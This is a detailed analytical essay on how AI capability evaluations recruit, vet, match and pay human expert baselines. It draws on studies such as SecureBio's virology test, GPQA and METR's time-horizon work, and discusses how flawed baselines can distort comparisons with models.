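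PhD experts at the 80th percentile scored 63% on this test, while the experts' consensus scored 80%. That gap makes sense if practical knowledge is patchy, with each person knowing the procedures they have used. The entry rule ensured that these people were scientists, but could not show which procedures they had tried.

Practical work has the opposite strengths. A technician who runs the same procedure every week has seen most of the ways it goes wrong and can often fix problems quickly. A police officer who has investigated smuggling knows which parts of a plan tend to attract attention. But practitioners may know that a remedy works without knowing why, so they may struggle when a case differs from their routine. Ten years of running one machine may also teach them little about any other, and in some routine jobs somebody else makes the difficult decisions.

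A written test doesn't measure practical skill directly either. TroubleshootingBench requires a short written answer, so a scientist who could fix the problem at the bench in ten minutes may do badly at describing the fix. This is partly fair when the comparison is with a chatbot, which can only give advice in words. But the best baseliners for such a test need both some practical skill and some ability to explain a fix in writing, so an entry rule that measures only one of these will pick some of the wrong people.

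### Whether status and years predict performance

Research on other professions gives reason to distrust senior titles and long careers as signs of skill. The evidence on status comes from *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman and colleagues, 2011), in which groups of experts predicted how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then answered them. The experts largely agreed about who among them was most expert, but their rankings were a poor guide to who gave the best answers.

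The finding applies most directly to tests where experts make estimates, such as the 14 external experts whom OpenAI surveyed about a threshold for Astra, or the graders who put probabilities on Amazon's attack plans. It is less clear that it applies to practical tasks, because colleagues in a laboratory can see whose experiments work and so may be better at judging each other's bench skills than at judging who estimates well. Still, professors whom an evaluator asks to name the best person in a field may name the most respected one instead.

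The largest body of evidence on years of experience is about doctors. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai systematically reviewed 62 evaluations that measured doctors' knowledge or quality of care and recorded their age or the time since they qualified. In 32 of the evaluations, performance declined with experience on every outcome, and in 13 more it declined on some outcomes and showed no relationship on the others. Another 13 found no relationship, and two found that performance rose and then fell. Only two found an improvement, one of them on only some outcomes.

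The review compared qualified doctors with each other, not with people who never studied medicine, so it does not show that training is useless. An evaluator choosing between two PhD scientists is likewise comparing people who have already met a fairly high minimum standard. The doctors' decline may reflect outdated knowledge more than lost skill, because medical guidelines change and older doctors learned earlier ones. A test of long-established laboratory technique might not show the same decline. In computer security, where software and defences change within a few years, the decline could plausibly be faster.

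The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued that what matters is deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to correct particular weaknesses, with feedback and repetition. Time in a job may teach so little because a professional who repeats familiar work gets little of this practice. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), which Ericsson wrote with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, compared ten of the best violin students at a music academy in Berlin with ten good ones and ten who were training to be music teachers. By the age of 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of about 7,400 hours, the good ones about 5,300 and the future teachers about 3,400.

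The violinists estimated their past practice from memory, and the study could not show that practice caused the difference, since talented children may also practise more. A later meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in professions. Measures of practice in professional work are rough, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, an evaluator would be unwise to expect a better group from replacing "ten years of experience" with "10,000 hours of practice".

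Ericsson's emphasis on feedback is more useful for writing entry rules. A bench scientist learns within days or weeks whether a culture has survived, and someone attacking a test network often learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, so years in those jobs may teach a good deal. A specialist who assesses possible biological attacks hardly ever learns whether an assessment was right, because such attacks are rare. Ten years in that job could produce wide knowledge and great confidence without much improvement in accuracy.

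A small study of computer security comes closer to the tasks in capability tests. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2020), Becker, Wiesen and colleagues had students find and remove a hidden ownership mark from an electronic circuit design. The students had taken a 14-week course in this kind of work. Becker and colleagues also recruited one professional, whom they accepted as an expert based on five years' experience and a self-rating of 4 out of 5.

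The expert finished in 162 minutes. The eight students took between 169 and 398 minutes, with an average of 254. Becker and colleagues took the expert's result as a sign that their students could stand in for experienced engineers.

One expert is too few to support that conclusion. Another professional with five years' experience might have needed 90 minutes, or 300. The researchers also chose the eight students from 22 volunteers, partly because they had solved over 95% of the training tasks, so the expert was being compared with good students. Still, the study illustrates the problem with a rule based on years, because an evaluator who required five years of experience would have turned away a student who was about as fast as the expert.

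The studies of violinists, doctors and reverse engineers cover different skills, and none measured baseliners for an AI test, so they support only a modest conclusion about entry rules. A minimum of relevant training is worth keeping, because untrained people can't be expected to answer virology questions. Beyond that minimum, extra years and higher titles are weak evidence of skill, and an evaluator who requires them may pay more for an older group that does no better.

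### Writing a rule around recent work

A better rule starts with the evaluator listing what a person must be able to do to answer the questions, then asking what an applicant with those abilities would have done recently. OpenAI's rule for the writers of TroubleshootingBench is a good model, because having personally used a procedure is closer to the skill being tested than any degree. An evaluator could apply much the same condition to test takers.

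The following examples are illustrations and don't come from a published standard.

| Rule based on a title or years | Rule based on recent work | What the applicant could provide |
|---|---|---|
| PhD in microbiology | Has personally maintained cell cultures within the past two years and has traced at least three failed experiments to their causes | A short account of one failure, confirmed by a colleague |
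| Ten years in cybersecurity | Has broken into systems like those in the test within the past two years, with the owner's permission | A client report with the names removed |
| Senior academic who studies terrorism | Has assessed the feasibility of real plots from case evidence within the past five years | A published analysis or a reference from an agency |

The word "personally" matters in the first example because the head of a laboratory can truthfully claim to have run hundreds of experiments that other people carried out. Asking applicants how much of the work they did without an AI system may also help, because someone who has relied on one for every recent diagnosis may be out of practice at diagnosing alone.

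The right time limit depends on how fast the field changes and how quickly people lose the skill. Two years is reasonable for attacks on current software. For basic laboratory technique it may be stricter than necessary, and it would exclude a capable scientist returning from a long parental leave. Evaluators can accept somewhat older work from applicants who did a great deal of it. Counting completed pieces of work is usually more informative than counting years, since one scientist may attempt a procedure weekly and another once a year.

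Recent work is harder to verify than a degree. Recruiters can check a degree with a phone call, but they need someone who understands experiments to judge an applicant's account of a failed one, which may be exaggerated. People from defence programmes may be unable to describe their work at all, so they need a different form of proof, perhaps a statement from a former supervisor with the right clearance. Each added condition also shrinks the pool, and conditions that are too demanding select unusually good professionals instead of ordinary ones. An evaluator who wants typical virologists should require recent virology work without requiring that it be impressive.

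Entry rules can keep requiring degrees where a degree measures something the job needs. For graders, a doctorate or a record of relevant publications is decent evidence that they can explain why a plan would fail. For baseliners on a practical test, it is better to accept a doctorate as one of several ways to qualify and to specify the others. A criterion such as "has run this type of experiment at least twenty times since 2024" leaves little room for interpretation, unlike AISI's phrase "equivalent professionals", which requires recruiters to decide what is equivalent.

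Evaluators should record each person's degree, years of experience and most recent practical work, even if only one of these decided admission. They can then compare the scores of people with and without doctorates, or of those who stopped lab work last year and those who stopped ten years ago. With a dozen baseliners, the differences will be hard to distinguish from chance, but if several evaluators collected the same details, they could combine their records and find out which entry rules select people who can do the work.

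## Matching experts to the specialty a task needs

Evaluators use an entry rule to choose who joins the expert group, but they still have to decide which questions each person answers. A virologist who has worked on influenza for ten years may meet every entry condition and still be asked about a method she has only read about. If she gets it wrong, the expert baseline falls, even though nobody who needed help with that method would have asked her.

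### How close a match can be

A person's work can fit a task at four levels. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level of match | In virology | In software | What the person may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Has a PhD in virology | Writes programs for a living | Knowledge of this area's methods |
| Subfield | Studies respiratory viruses | Writes data-analysis software | Practice with the procedure in question |
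| Technique | Often measures how much live virus a sample contains | Often uses the same statistical method | Knowledge of how this set-up differs from the usual one |
| Particular system | Has done that measurement with the same virus and the same cells | Maintains the program that has the fault | Very little, but may simply remember the answer |

Someone from a neighbouring field can be a better match for a task than someone from the field itself. For example, a veterinary scientist may carry out a procedure every week that a computational virologist has never tried. This is one reason the label "PhD virologist" is so uninformative, and why McCaslin and colleagues require reports to give the experts' specific domains.

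GPQA, a 2023 test of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives a rough idea of how much even the broadest level of matching matters. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, a page that tracks scores on the test, people with PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite extensive web research. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, a critical commentary, describes these outsiders as PhD candidates in other domains. An evaluator who recruited "doctoral-level scientists" without asking about their fields could have ended up with either group's score, or anything in between.

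Some of that gap is by design, because the test's makers wanted questions that outsiders couldn't answer by searching the web. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. But evaluators often choose questions for dangerous capability tests the same way, so a large gap is plausible there too.

### What mismatched questions do to a baseline

Suppose that experts score 40% on questions within their specialty and 15% on questions outside it. If the evaluator hands out the questions without checking, and half of them go to people from the wrong specialty, the baseline is the average of the two scores:

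0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% = 27.5%

A model that scores 30% is 10 points behind the people who know the subject, even though it appears to beat the expert baseline by 2.5 points.

More generally, if *u* is the share of answers that come from mismatched people, the baseline is (1 − *u*) times the matched score plus *u* times the unmatched score. With the same 40% and 15%, it falls like this:

| Share of mismatched answers | Expert baseline | Result for a model that scores 30% |
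|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10 points behind |
| 20% | 35% | 5 points behind |
| 40% | 30% | Level |
| 50% | 27.5% | 2.5 points ahead |
| 100% | 15% | 15 points ahead |

In GPQA, specialists in a question's field scored 65%, and specialists in other fields scored 34%. At those rates, every 10% of answers that came from the wrong specialists would lower the baseline by about three percentage points.

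Evaluators can fix this problem by computing the baseline only from answers given by experts in the specialty each question needs. They also need to score the model on those same questions, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. Recruiting 200 experts instead of 20 makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct the error if the evaluator assigns questions just as carelessly.

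The evaluator needs a way to tell which answers came from experts in the specialty the task needs. Experts can name their own areas, or the evaluator can map them to topics or ask for evidence of recent work.

### Letting experts name their own areas

SecureBio relied on experts' self-declared areas of expertise for its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems with laboratory methods that could serve both medical research and misuse. The virologists it recruited averaged just under six years of graduate-level research, and the minimum was one year. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental scenario, and the test taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could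 answer with a web search. That left 322, of which 221 include an image.

For the baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist a set of questions matched to their self-declared areas of expertise. It intended to test them on methods they counted among their best, which is fairer than asking any virologist about any virology method. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a forum post about the results.

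In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared it with each virologist on that person's own question set, and it outscored 94% of them. The second comparison is more reliable because one person's set may be harder than another's. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored higher, reaching 57.4% in April 2026. SecureBio reported that frontier models had surpassed the human-expert baselines when it announced a public dashboard of its test scores.

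It is still worth asking why trained virologists got nearly four out of five questions wrong in areas they had chosen themselves.

Virologists' specialties may be narrower than the areas they declared. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls taking failed experiments to several colleagues, who had each spent between two and twenty years on variations of a specific technique. If practical knowledge is divided that finely, an expert who declares a whole area and works alone will get many questions that fall within their subfield but concern techniques a colleague knows better.

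The questions were also hard because SecureBio had removed those that a web search could answer, so internet access could not have helped the baseliners much. However, this filtering is unlikely to explain all of the low score, since specialists scored 65% on GPQA, which was also designed to resist web searches. The comparison is only suggestive because the two tests differ in format and subject.

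The answer keys may also have lowered experts' scores. They record a consensus, so an expert who would have rescued the experiment another way would presumably lose the mark. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus and that models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because their training data contain the views of so many specialists. It also noticed a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and some of those keys could be wrong.

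Two additions to the test would help separate these explanations. Baseliners could state which procedures they had carried out themselves. If they scored much higher on questions about those procedures, that would point to narrow specialties. Several well-matched experts could also answer the same question independently. If they agreed with each other but not with the answer key, the key would be suspect. If their answers were all different, the question might be too hard or have no settled answer.

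Even without that information, the mismatch formula puts a rough limit on how much narrow specialties could matter. Suppose half the questions fell outside what the baseliners had practised, and they got all of those wrong. To average 22.1% overall, they must have scored 44.2% on the other half, about level with o3 but well below Mythos Preview's 57.4%. For matched virologists to equal Mythos Preview, more than 60% of the questions would have to have been mismatched. So narrow specialties might overturn the 2025 result, but they are unlikely to overturn the 2026 one. The calculation doesn't account for faulty answer keys, which would affect matched and unmatched experts alike.

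The matching in this one test has wide consequences. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a report on SecureBio's work, states that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in model cards or risk frameworks.

Asking experts to declare their own specialties takes little effort, and they usually know better than a recruiter what they can do. But people who are paid for each question they answer have a reason to overstate their expertise, and cautious people understate theirs. Someone may also name the field of a doctorate finished twelve years ago. An evaluator can reduce these errors by asking about procedures ("Have you done this yourself in the past two years?") instead of fields. If baseliners see a problem before saying whether it falls within their expertise, they may say that the ones they find difficult fall outside it, and the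 matched score will be too high.

### Mapping experts to subfields

Evaluators can assign experts to topics based on their records instead of letting the experts choose. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test of whether AI models can predict the results of scientific experiments. Its published mapping of experts to topics is unusually detailed, though the test isn't a dangerous capability evaluation. The 405 questions come from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts scored about 20% and the models between 14% and 26%, so a small change in the human score would change how many models outscored the experts.

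Sehwag and colleagues write that they matched the subfields to individual specialisations, so that people answered questions within their area of active research. Their own list of who covered what is much less tidy than this suggests, so the claim is hard to accept in full. Zoology appears among the specialties of the people assigned to optics, quantum physics and particle physics, and software engineering appears under immunology. Analytical chemistry has 18 questions and 17 different listed specialties, including digital technologies applied to education. Some of these mismatches may be only apparent, since a person can have more than one specialty and a label may record an old degree.

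The matching may have been untidy because the group was small. The published percentages fit a group of 39 people, made up of 19 biologists, 13 chemists and 7 physicists. Seven physicists could not easily cover nine physics subfields with an active researcher in each. The accuracy figures also fit exactly one answer per question: 26 right out of 100 in physics, 9 out of 102 in chemistry and 47 out of 203 in biology, for a total of 405 questions. If so, only one person answered each question, and there was no second expert's answer to help reveal a bad match.

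The experts scored 8.82% in chemistry, compared with 26% in physics and about 23% in biology. Around 40% of the questions across all subjects are multiple choice with three or four options. If chemistry has the same mix and each of those questions has one right answer, someone who guessed at them and got everything else wrong would average at least 10%. The models also tended to do worst in chemistry, so the questions are probably hard, but a poor match between the experts' specialties and the questions could also explain the experts' low score.

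The baseliners rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. This is some evidence in their favour, because people with no relevant knowledge could hardly have sorted the questions so well. The models' accuracy also rose with these ratings, which suggests that the ratings reflected a property of the questions and not only each person's familiarity with them.

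Having the evaluator match experts to specialties removes the temptation for experts to overclaim, and it produces a record that outsiders can check, as they can here. But whoever does the matching needs to understand the subject. "Biochemistry" and "chemical biology" look interchangeable to a recruiter, and two people with the same job title may have no technique in common.

### Using evidence of recent work

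Matching people to questions by their recent work comes closest to matching them by technique. An evaluator who already requires recent work from its experts can use the same information to assign the questions. For example, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design AI research experiments, used 24 people whose research experience related directly to their tasks and paid each of them to review the relevant literature before starting.

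Selecting experts by records of their past work suits fields where those records show who did what. A programmer's contributions to a public project are easy to inspect, while a biology paper with twelve authors shows which techniques the group used but often not who used them. Relying on such records also favours people whose work is public, who may differ from the rest of the reference population.

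A reasonable compromise is to start with the procedures experts say they know and check a sample of them, perhaps by having a specialist talk to each expert for ten minutes about how the procedure tends to fail.

### Maintainers and outside contractors

The most striking evidence on the closest level of match, familiarity with a particular system, comes from software. METR normally times contractors on self-contained tasks, then uses the times to express how long a task an AI model can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also used tasks closer to everyday work, comparing outside contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories on real problems from that repository. Both groups could program, but the contractors lacked context that experienced staff use and the task description leaves out, such as where similar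 faults have occurred before.

The maintainers were roughly 5 to 18 times faster on the four problems that both groups attempted:

| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's mark out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a program that stops because it can't find a file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
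| One part of a two-part problem (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

A mark of 0.25 meant the solution needed changes before anyone could use it, so the gap on the statistical problem was larger than it appears from the times.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same problems to three AI models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates were worse than the maintainers' times would predict but consistent with the contractors' times. For example, the problem with the comments took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. Since o1 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 39 minutes, this result would be surprising for a five-minute task but expected for a 93-minute one.

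Kwa and colleagues concluded that METR's time measure may correspond better to the work of a person with little context than to the work of an experienced insider. That conclusion is based on only four problems and three models that are now old. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools and had to find out what a particular program was for, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger body of code around the problem. The performance of a newer model that handles large bodies of code better might therefore no longer track the contractors' times.

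Unfamiliarity with the code seems to add most to short tasks. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try six problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bugs in public software. Annotators had already estimated how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. The four problems estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimate. Learning the code may take about the same time whatever the task, which would multiply the time for a quick repair but add proportionally little to a long one. If so, a baseline from outsiders exaggerates the difficulty of short tasks and is about right for long ones.

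Graders should also have the specialty a task needs. When maintainers marked solutions to the repository problems, their marks correlated with each other at 88–91%, while the contractors' marks correlated at only 50–60%. These correlations measure how similarly graders ranked the solutions, not how often they gave the same mark. The maintainers were also faster, taking 3.5 minutes per solution versus 8. An evaluator who can find only a few people who know a system well may therefore get more from them as graders than as baseliners.

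### When a very close match misleads

The expert whose specialty most closely matches the task is the right baseline only if the reference population is equally close to the task. For a threshold about novices, that population often isn't, because a lone attacker could never reach someone who has spent fifteen years refining the exact procedure the attacker keeps failing at.

In the worked example, the model scores 30%, matched specialists score 40%, and a scientist from another specialty would score 15%. If that scientist is the best adviser an attacker could realistically find, the model answers twice as many questions correctly as anyone the attacker could ask. An evaluator who compared the model only with the matched specialists would be falsely reassured that it can't replace an expert.

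The 27.5% baseline still represents neither group. An evaluator who wants to know how scientists outside the specialty perform should recruit them on purpose, give them all the questions and describe them as such in the report.

The right baseliner also depends on familiarity with the particular system. Suppose a test measures whether a model can break into a company's network. The engineer who built the network might find the weak point in minutes, but an outside attacker would start without that knowledge, so a skilled stranger is the better baseliner. If the threat is a disgruntled employee, the engineer would be the right choice. Insiders are also the right baseliners for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because it concerns replacing the company's own researchers, who know its code. Outside contractors would take longer on each task than those researchers, so using them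 as the baseline would make the model look closer to replacing the researchers than it is.

When an expert's specialty matches the task very closely, the test may also measure memory instead of skill. A scientist who has seen the same fault with the same cells may recall the answer without diagnosing anything. That advantage is legitimate if the adviser in the threat model would also have it. However, the evaluator should exclude any baseliner who was involved in the incident the question is based on.

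The more closely experts must match a task, the fewer people qualify. If a test covers 20 techniques and the evaluator wants three experts for each, it may need up to 60 baseliners, depending on how many techniques each person knows. An evaluator who can afford only 12 will probably have nobody for some techniques. It is better to leave those questions out of the comparison than to give them to whoever has time left. The baseline then covers less of the test and is less precise, but it still measures people on work they know how to do.

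## Recruiting through contractors and professional networks

Once evaluators have decided who qualifies and which specialties a test covers, they have to find people who fit. They can pay an agency to supply baseliners, ask colleagues for referrals, or approach strangers at conferences or by email. Each channel reaches some qualified people more easily than others. The expert baseline will be too low if the people a channel misses are better at the task than those it finds, and too high if they are worse.

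How evaluators recruit people is a separate choice from how they pay them. METR, for example, paid contractors to attempt its long software tasks but found most of these contractors through its employees' professional contacts. Its results may therefore reflect both the pay scheme and the network it recruited from.

### Paid contractors and expert marketplaces

To hire contractors, an evaluator writes a description of the work, hours and pay, then publishes it or gives it to an agency. Applicants send evidence of their skill. Those who pass sign a contract, usually with a promise of confidentiality, and get access to the questions or to a computer set up for the task.

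METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advert for baseliners, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. Applicants could live anywhere and choose their own hours, but METR expected at least 16 hours of work by the end of January. It judged applicants by a sample task, so they didn't need impressive credentials.

Agencies now advertise jobs specifically for baseliners. Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies specialists to AI laboratories, posted one advert titled *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks (Train AI Models Part Time!)*. Recruits attempt machine-learning research tasks under the same limits on time and computing power as the AI agents. The words in brackets suggest that the same pool of people is also paid to train AI models. If so, some baseliners may have practised on similar tasks, and the tested model may have learned from their colleagues'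 answers.

These jobs pay well by most standards, but not by the standards of the people baseliners are meant to represent. In *Bounty*, an early request for test tasks, METR described its reference worker as a randomly selected engineer who earns $100–200 an hour and knows the programming language but didn't write the code. The table compares that rate with what baseliners have earned. The second row comes from METR's description of its main set of software tasks, as quoted in Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*. The last row comes from Mercor's *ML Research Engineer*, another listing for the agency job.

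| Person | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| METR's reference engineer | $100–200 |
| Baseliners on METR's main task set | $50–100, plus $25–150 in bonuses |
| Baseliners in METR's advert | $100, plus up to $150 in bonuses |
| Baseliners in Mercor's listing | $75–90 |

An engineer at the top of METR's range would lose money by taking most of this work. Mercor also requires at least 20 hours a week, which few people with full-time jobs can spare. So the applicants probably include many freelancers, students, people between jobs and people in countries with lower salaries. Some will be excellent, but an evaluator can't assume that people with 20 free hours a week are as skilled as people with less free time.

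Contractors are probably the fastest channel, since an agency may already work with suitable people, and someone working 20 hours a week can finish two eight-hour tasks in that time. They are also the most expensive. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), a METR researcher roughly recalled that baselines for the main task set cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks cost even more, but he expected baselining to become the larger expense as tasks lengthen. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a month-long task (about 167 hours) would cost $16,700, and three attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $5 million.

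This channel suits programming better than laboratory science. Programmers already do paid work remotely, while a technician who excels at growing viruses has little reason to join an online marketplace. Evaluators also can't safely show hazardous questions to hundreds of unvetted applicants.

### What a platform can check

Two tests of ordinary professional work show what vetting through a platform can achieve. The experts in both tests wrote or graded tasks rather than providing a baseline, but an evaluator could vet baseliners the same way.

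Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, built a test from 322 jobs on Upwork, the freelance marketplace where they work. They recruited only freelancers with a 100% job satisfaction score and one of the site's two top-rated badges. That record is hard to fake because it requires a series of satisfied clients. But clients also reward punctuality and good manners, and many can't judge the technical quality of what they bought. A freelancer who takes on difficult projects and fails at one could lose a perfect score, so this rule may exclude people who would do well on hard tasks. That exclusion was less of a problem for UpBench, whose jobs were simple and well defined.

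The freelancers had together worked 96,000 hours on the platform and earned over $1 million. If the two totals cover the same work, their average pay could have been as low as about $10 an hour. Such low pay makes them a doubtful substitute for engineers paid $100 an hour, although it doesn't prove low skill, especially in an international market.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a test from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, drew on more than 1,000 experts who had registered directly or come through referrals and agencies. They needed at least three years of practical experience, and they had to pass an exam in their field and complete a trial task, which a senior specialist reviewed. The trial is the most useful of these checks because it involves the job itself. ByteDance also let each expert submit no more than three tasks, which prevented a few people from dominating the test, and a similar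 cap would be sensible for baseliners.

Exams and trial tasks make a false degree less useful because applicants have to show they can do the work. They are less reliable when unsupervised, since a friend or an AI model could complete them. A short video call in which applicants explain how they reached their solution would catch many of these cases.

The same trick is possible during the real test. A baseliner who secretly uses a capable AI model will usually score higher or finish sooner, which makes the tested model look less dangerous by comparison. METR recorded its contractors' screens and audio, and Kwa and colleagues excluded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, so some of these well-paid professionals apparently broke the rule while being recorded. Kwa and colleagues don't say how many, and a screen recording would not show someone using AI on a phone.

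METR allowed AI tools on a separate set of eight-hour research tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the human scores. The risk was probably smaller for virologists, at least when SecureBio made its virology test. SecureBio later asked some participants whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. The question didn't cover use during the test, though, and the answers may be out of date.

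### Pay and effort among METR's contractors

METR's contractors averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Witkin, 140 people made 563 attempts at the main task set, or about four each.

METR paid baseliners by the hour and added two bonuses. Anyone who completed a task successfully received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average. The table shows how these rules apply to a contractor on $100 an hour and a task with an average time of four hours.

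| What the contractor does | Hours worked | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at average speed | 4 | $600 | $150 |
| Succeeds slowly | 6 | $800 | $133 |
| Succeeds faster than everyone else | 2 | $800 | $400 |
| Works a full day and fails | 8 | $800 | $100 |
| Gives up early | 1 | $100 | $100 |

Witkin argues that paying by the hour is a terrible way to measure how long people take, because most contractors could earn more by working slowly. In the table, the slow worker earns $200 more than the average one, but less per hour. The argument therefore applies mainly to contractors who had a fixed number of tasks, since those who could go straight on to another task had good reason to work fast.

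They also had good reason to abandon difficult tasks. A contractor who was stuck and saw a one-in-five chance of success after four more hours could expect to earn $440 for those hours ($400 for the time, plus a fifth of the $200 bonus). Four hours on a new task with a four-in-five chance of success would bring in an expected $560. The contractor also had reason to submit a guess before leaving the first task, since it took no time and could earn that task's bonus too.

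Kwa and colleagues, who were trying to collect successful attempts, acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who had supplied a task to METR complains about the same incentives and adds that METR effectively stopped attempts after eight hours.

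The contractors' own time horizon, the length of task they completed half the time, was about one and a half hours. Kwa and colleagues would have expected about eight, because METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours on each task. They consider the human figure artificially low, since people often failed because they lacked the right expertise or lost interest. They give OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, so a careless reader could conclude that o3 had already overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

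The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the human success rates anyway, because an imperfect human comparison is better than a fixed 50% target. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate falls to that of the contractors. The result is extremely sensitive to how hard the contractors tried. One version of the analysis is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, but its discussion calculates that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, would have a horizon of 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people did about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks.

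A swing this large is possible when the success rates of people and the model fall at nearly the same pace as tasks get longer. The two curves are then almost parallel, so a modest shift in either one moves the crossing point a long way. The author's estimate of when models would match people on tasks of any length moved much less, from early to late 2026. Still, a comparison that depends so heavily on the experts' motivation is not a sound basis for judging whether a model has overtaken them.

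An evaluator could reduce the problem by guaranteeing eight hours' pay for each long task, offering a large bonus for success, and withholding the next task until the eight hours are over. Contractors would then gain nothing by giving up early. This costs more per attempt, and some people would sit out the remaining hours without trying, but the evaluator could identify most of them from the recordings.

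### Contacts and referrals

Recruiting through a network begins with asking colleagues who could do the task. People who agree to do it suggest others, who suggest more. Survey researchers call this snowball sampling. The first baseliners may start within days because they already trust the person who asked them. The evaluator saves the agency's fee, but staff spend time on messages and calls, and recruits may still expect normal pay. In hazardous fields, a personal recommendation also serves as a rough security check.

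The main weakness of recruiting through professional networks is that people tend to know others like themselves. Scientists recommend those they trained with, who learned the same techniques from the same supervisor. If three of them give the same answer to a troubleshooting question, the evaluator may have recorded one laboratory's habit three times.

When a sample includes several colleagues from each laboratory, survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent people as about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the sample size, *m* is the number of people from each laboratory, and *r* is the correlation between colleagues' scores. For example, twelve virologists, four from each of three laboratories, with a correlation of 0.3, provide about as much information as six independent virologists (12 / 1.9). An evaluator who treats them as twelve independent people will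 report too narrow a margin of error.

A shared outlook among recruits can matter, as can shared training. METR's advert appeared on a New Zealand job board for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such people may accept lower pay and persist with a dull task because they think the result is important. Their persistence would raise the baseline above that of equally skilled people who came only for the money. Their opinions can hardly change whether a program passes an automatic check, but matter more when experts grade attack plans or say where a threshold should be, since someone who already believes AI models are dangerous may give higher estimates.

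Networks also concentrate experts in one country. About 61% of the contributors to *Xpertbench* came from leading Chinese universities and research institutions, although more than 200 others came from institutions abroad. Local knowledge is essential for tasks about a country's law or schools. But laboratory training and equipment vary between countries, so a laboratory science baseline from one country may not hold elsewhere. Secrecy rules will often restrict a panel of weapons specialists to one country, whatever the evaluator does.

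Witkin's strongest objection to METR's baselines is that it is unscientific to describe the times of a few people from one social circle as the time a task takes "humans". People METR had found mainly through its own employees made 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks in its main set, or about three per task.

This criticism of the word "humans" is fair, but METR never wanted a random sample of humanity. In the interview with Filan, the METR researcher said it wanted people who would naturally do such tasks at work and had a reasonable amount of expertise. The contractors may not have been typical of those people. Their education suggests that they were stronger than average, but they often worked outside their specialties and on code they didn't know, which made them slower, as the comparison with METR's own maintainers showed. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts, they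 found that contractors spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. These differences bias the baselines in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

METR gave no comment before Witkin's essay appeared. Its general answer to critics (METR, 2026) doesn't discuss recruitment through staff contacts. In it, METR accepted that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than its baseliners, but argued that the trend in its results was more important than the horizon of any one model. It added that errors in the human times would hardly affect the trend because task lengths differ by a factor of roughly 10,000.

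Witkin had anticipated this defence. He argues that experts with the right specialty would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, so METR's times are too long mainly for long tasks. Correcting them would narrow the gap between the times for the longest and shortest tasks and make AI progress look slower.

Kwa and colleagues report that horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, about 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If the baseline times were right for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, the true growth would be roughly 660-fold, or 9.4 doublings, and the average doubling time would rise from about seven months to eight and a half. If the longest times were 18 times too long, the largest gap between maintainers and contractors, the doubling time would rise to between ten and eleven months. Witkin is right that the error would change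 the trend, but growth would still be rapid and exponential.

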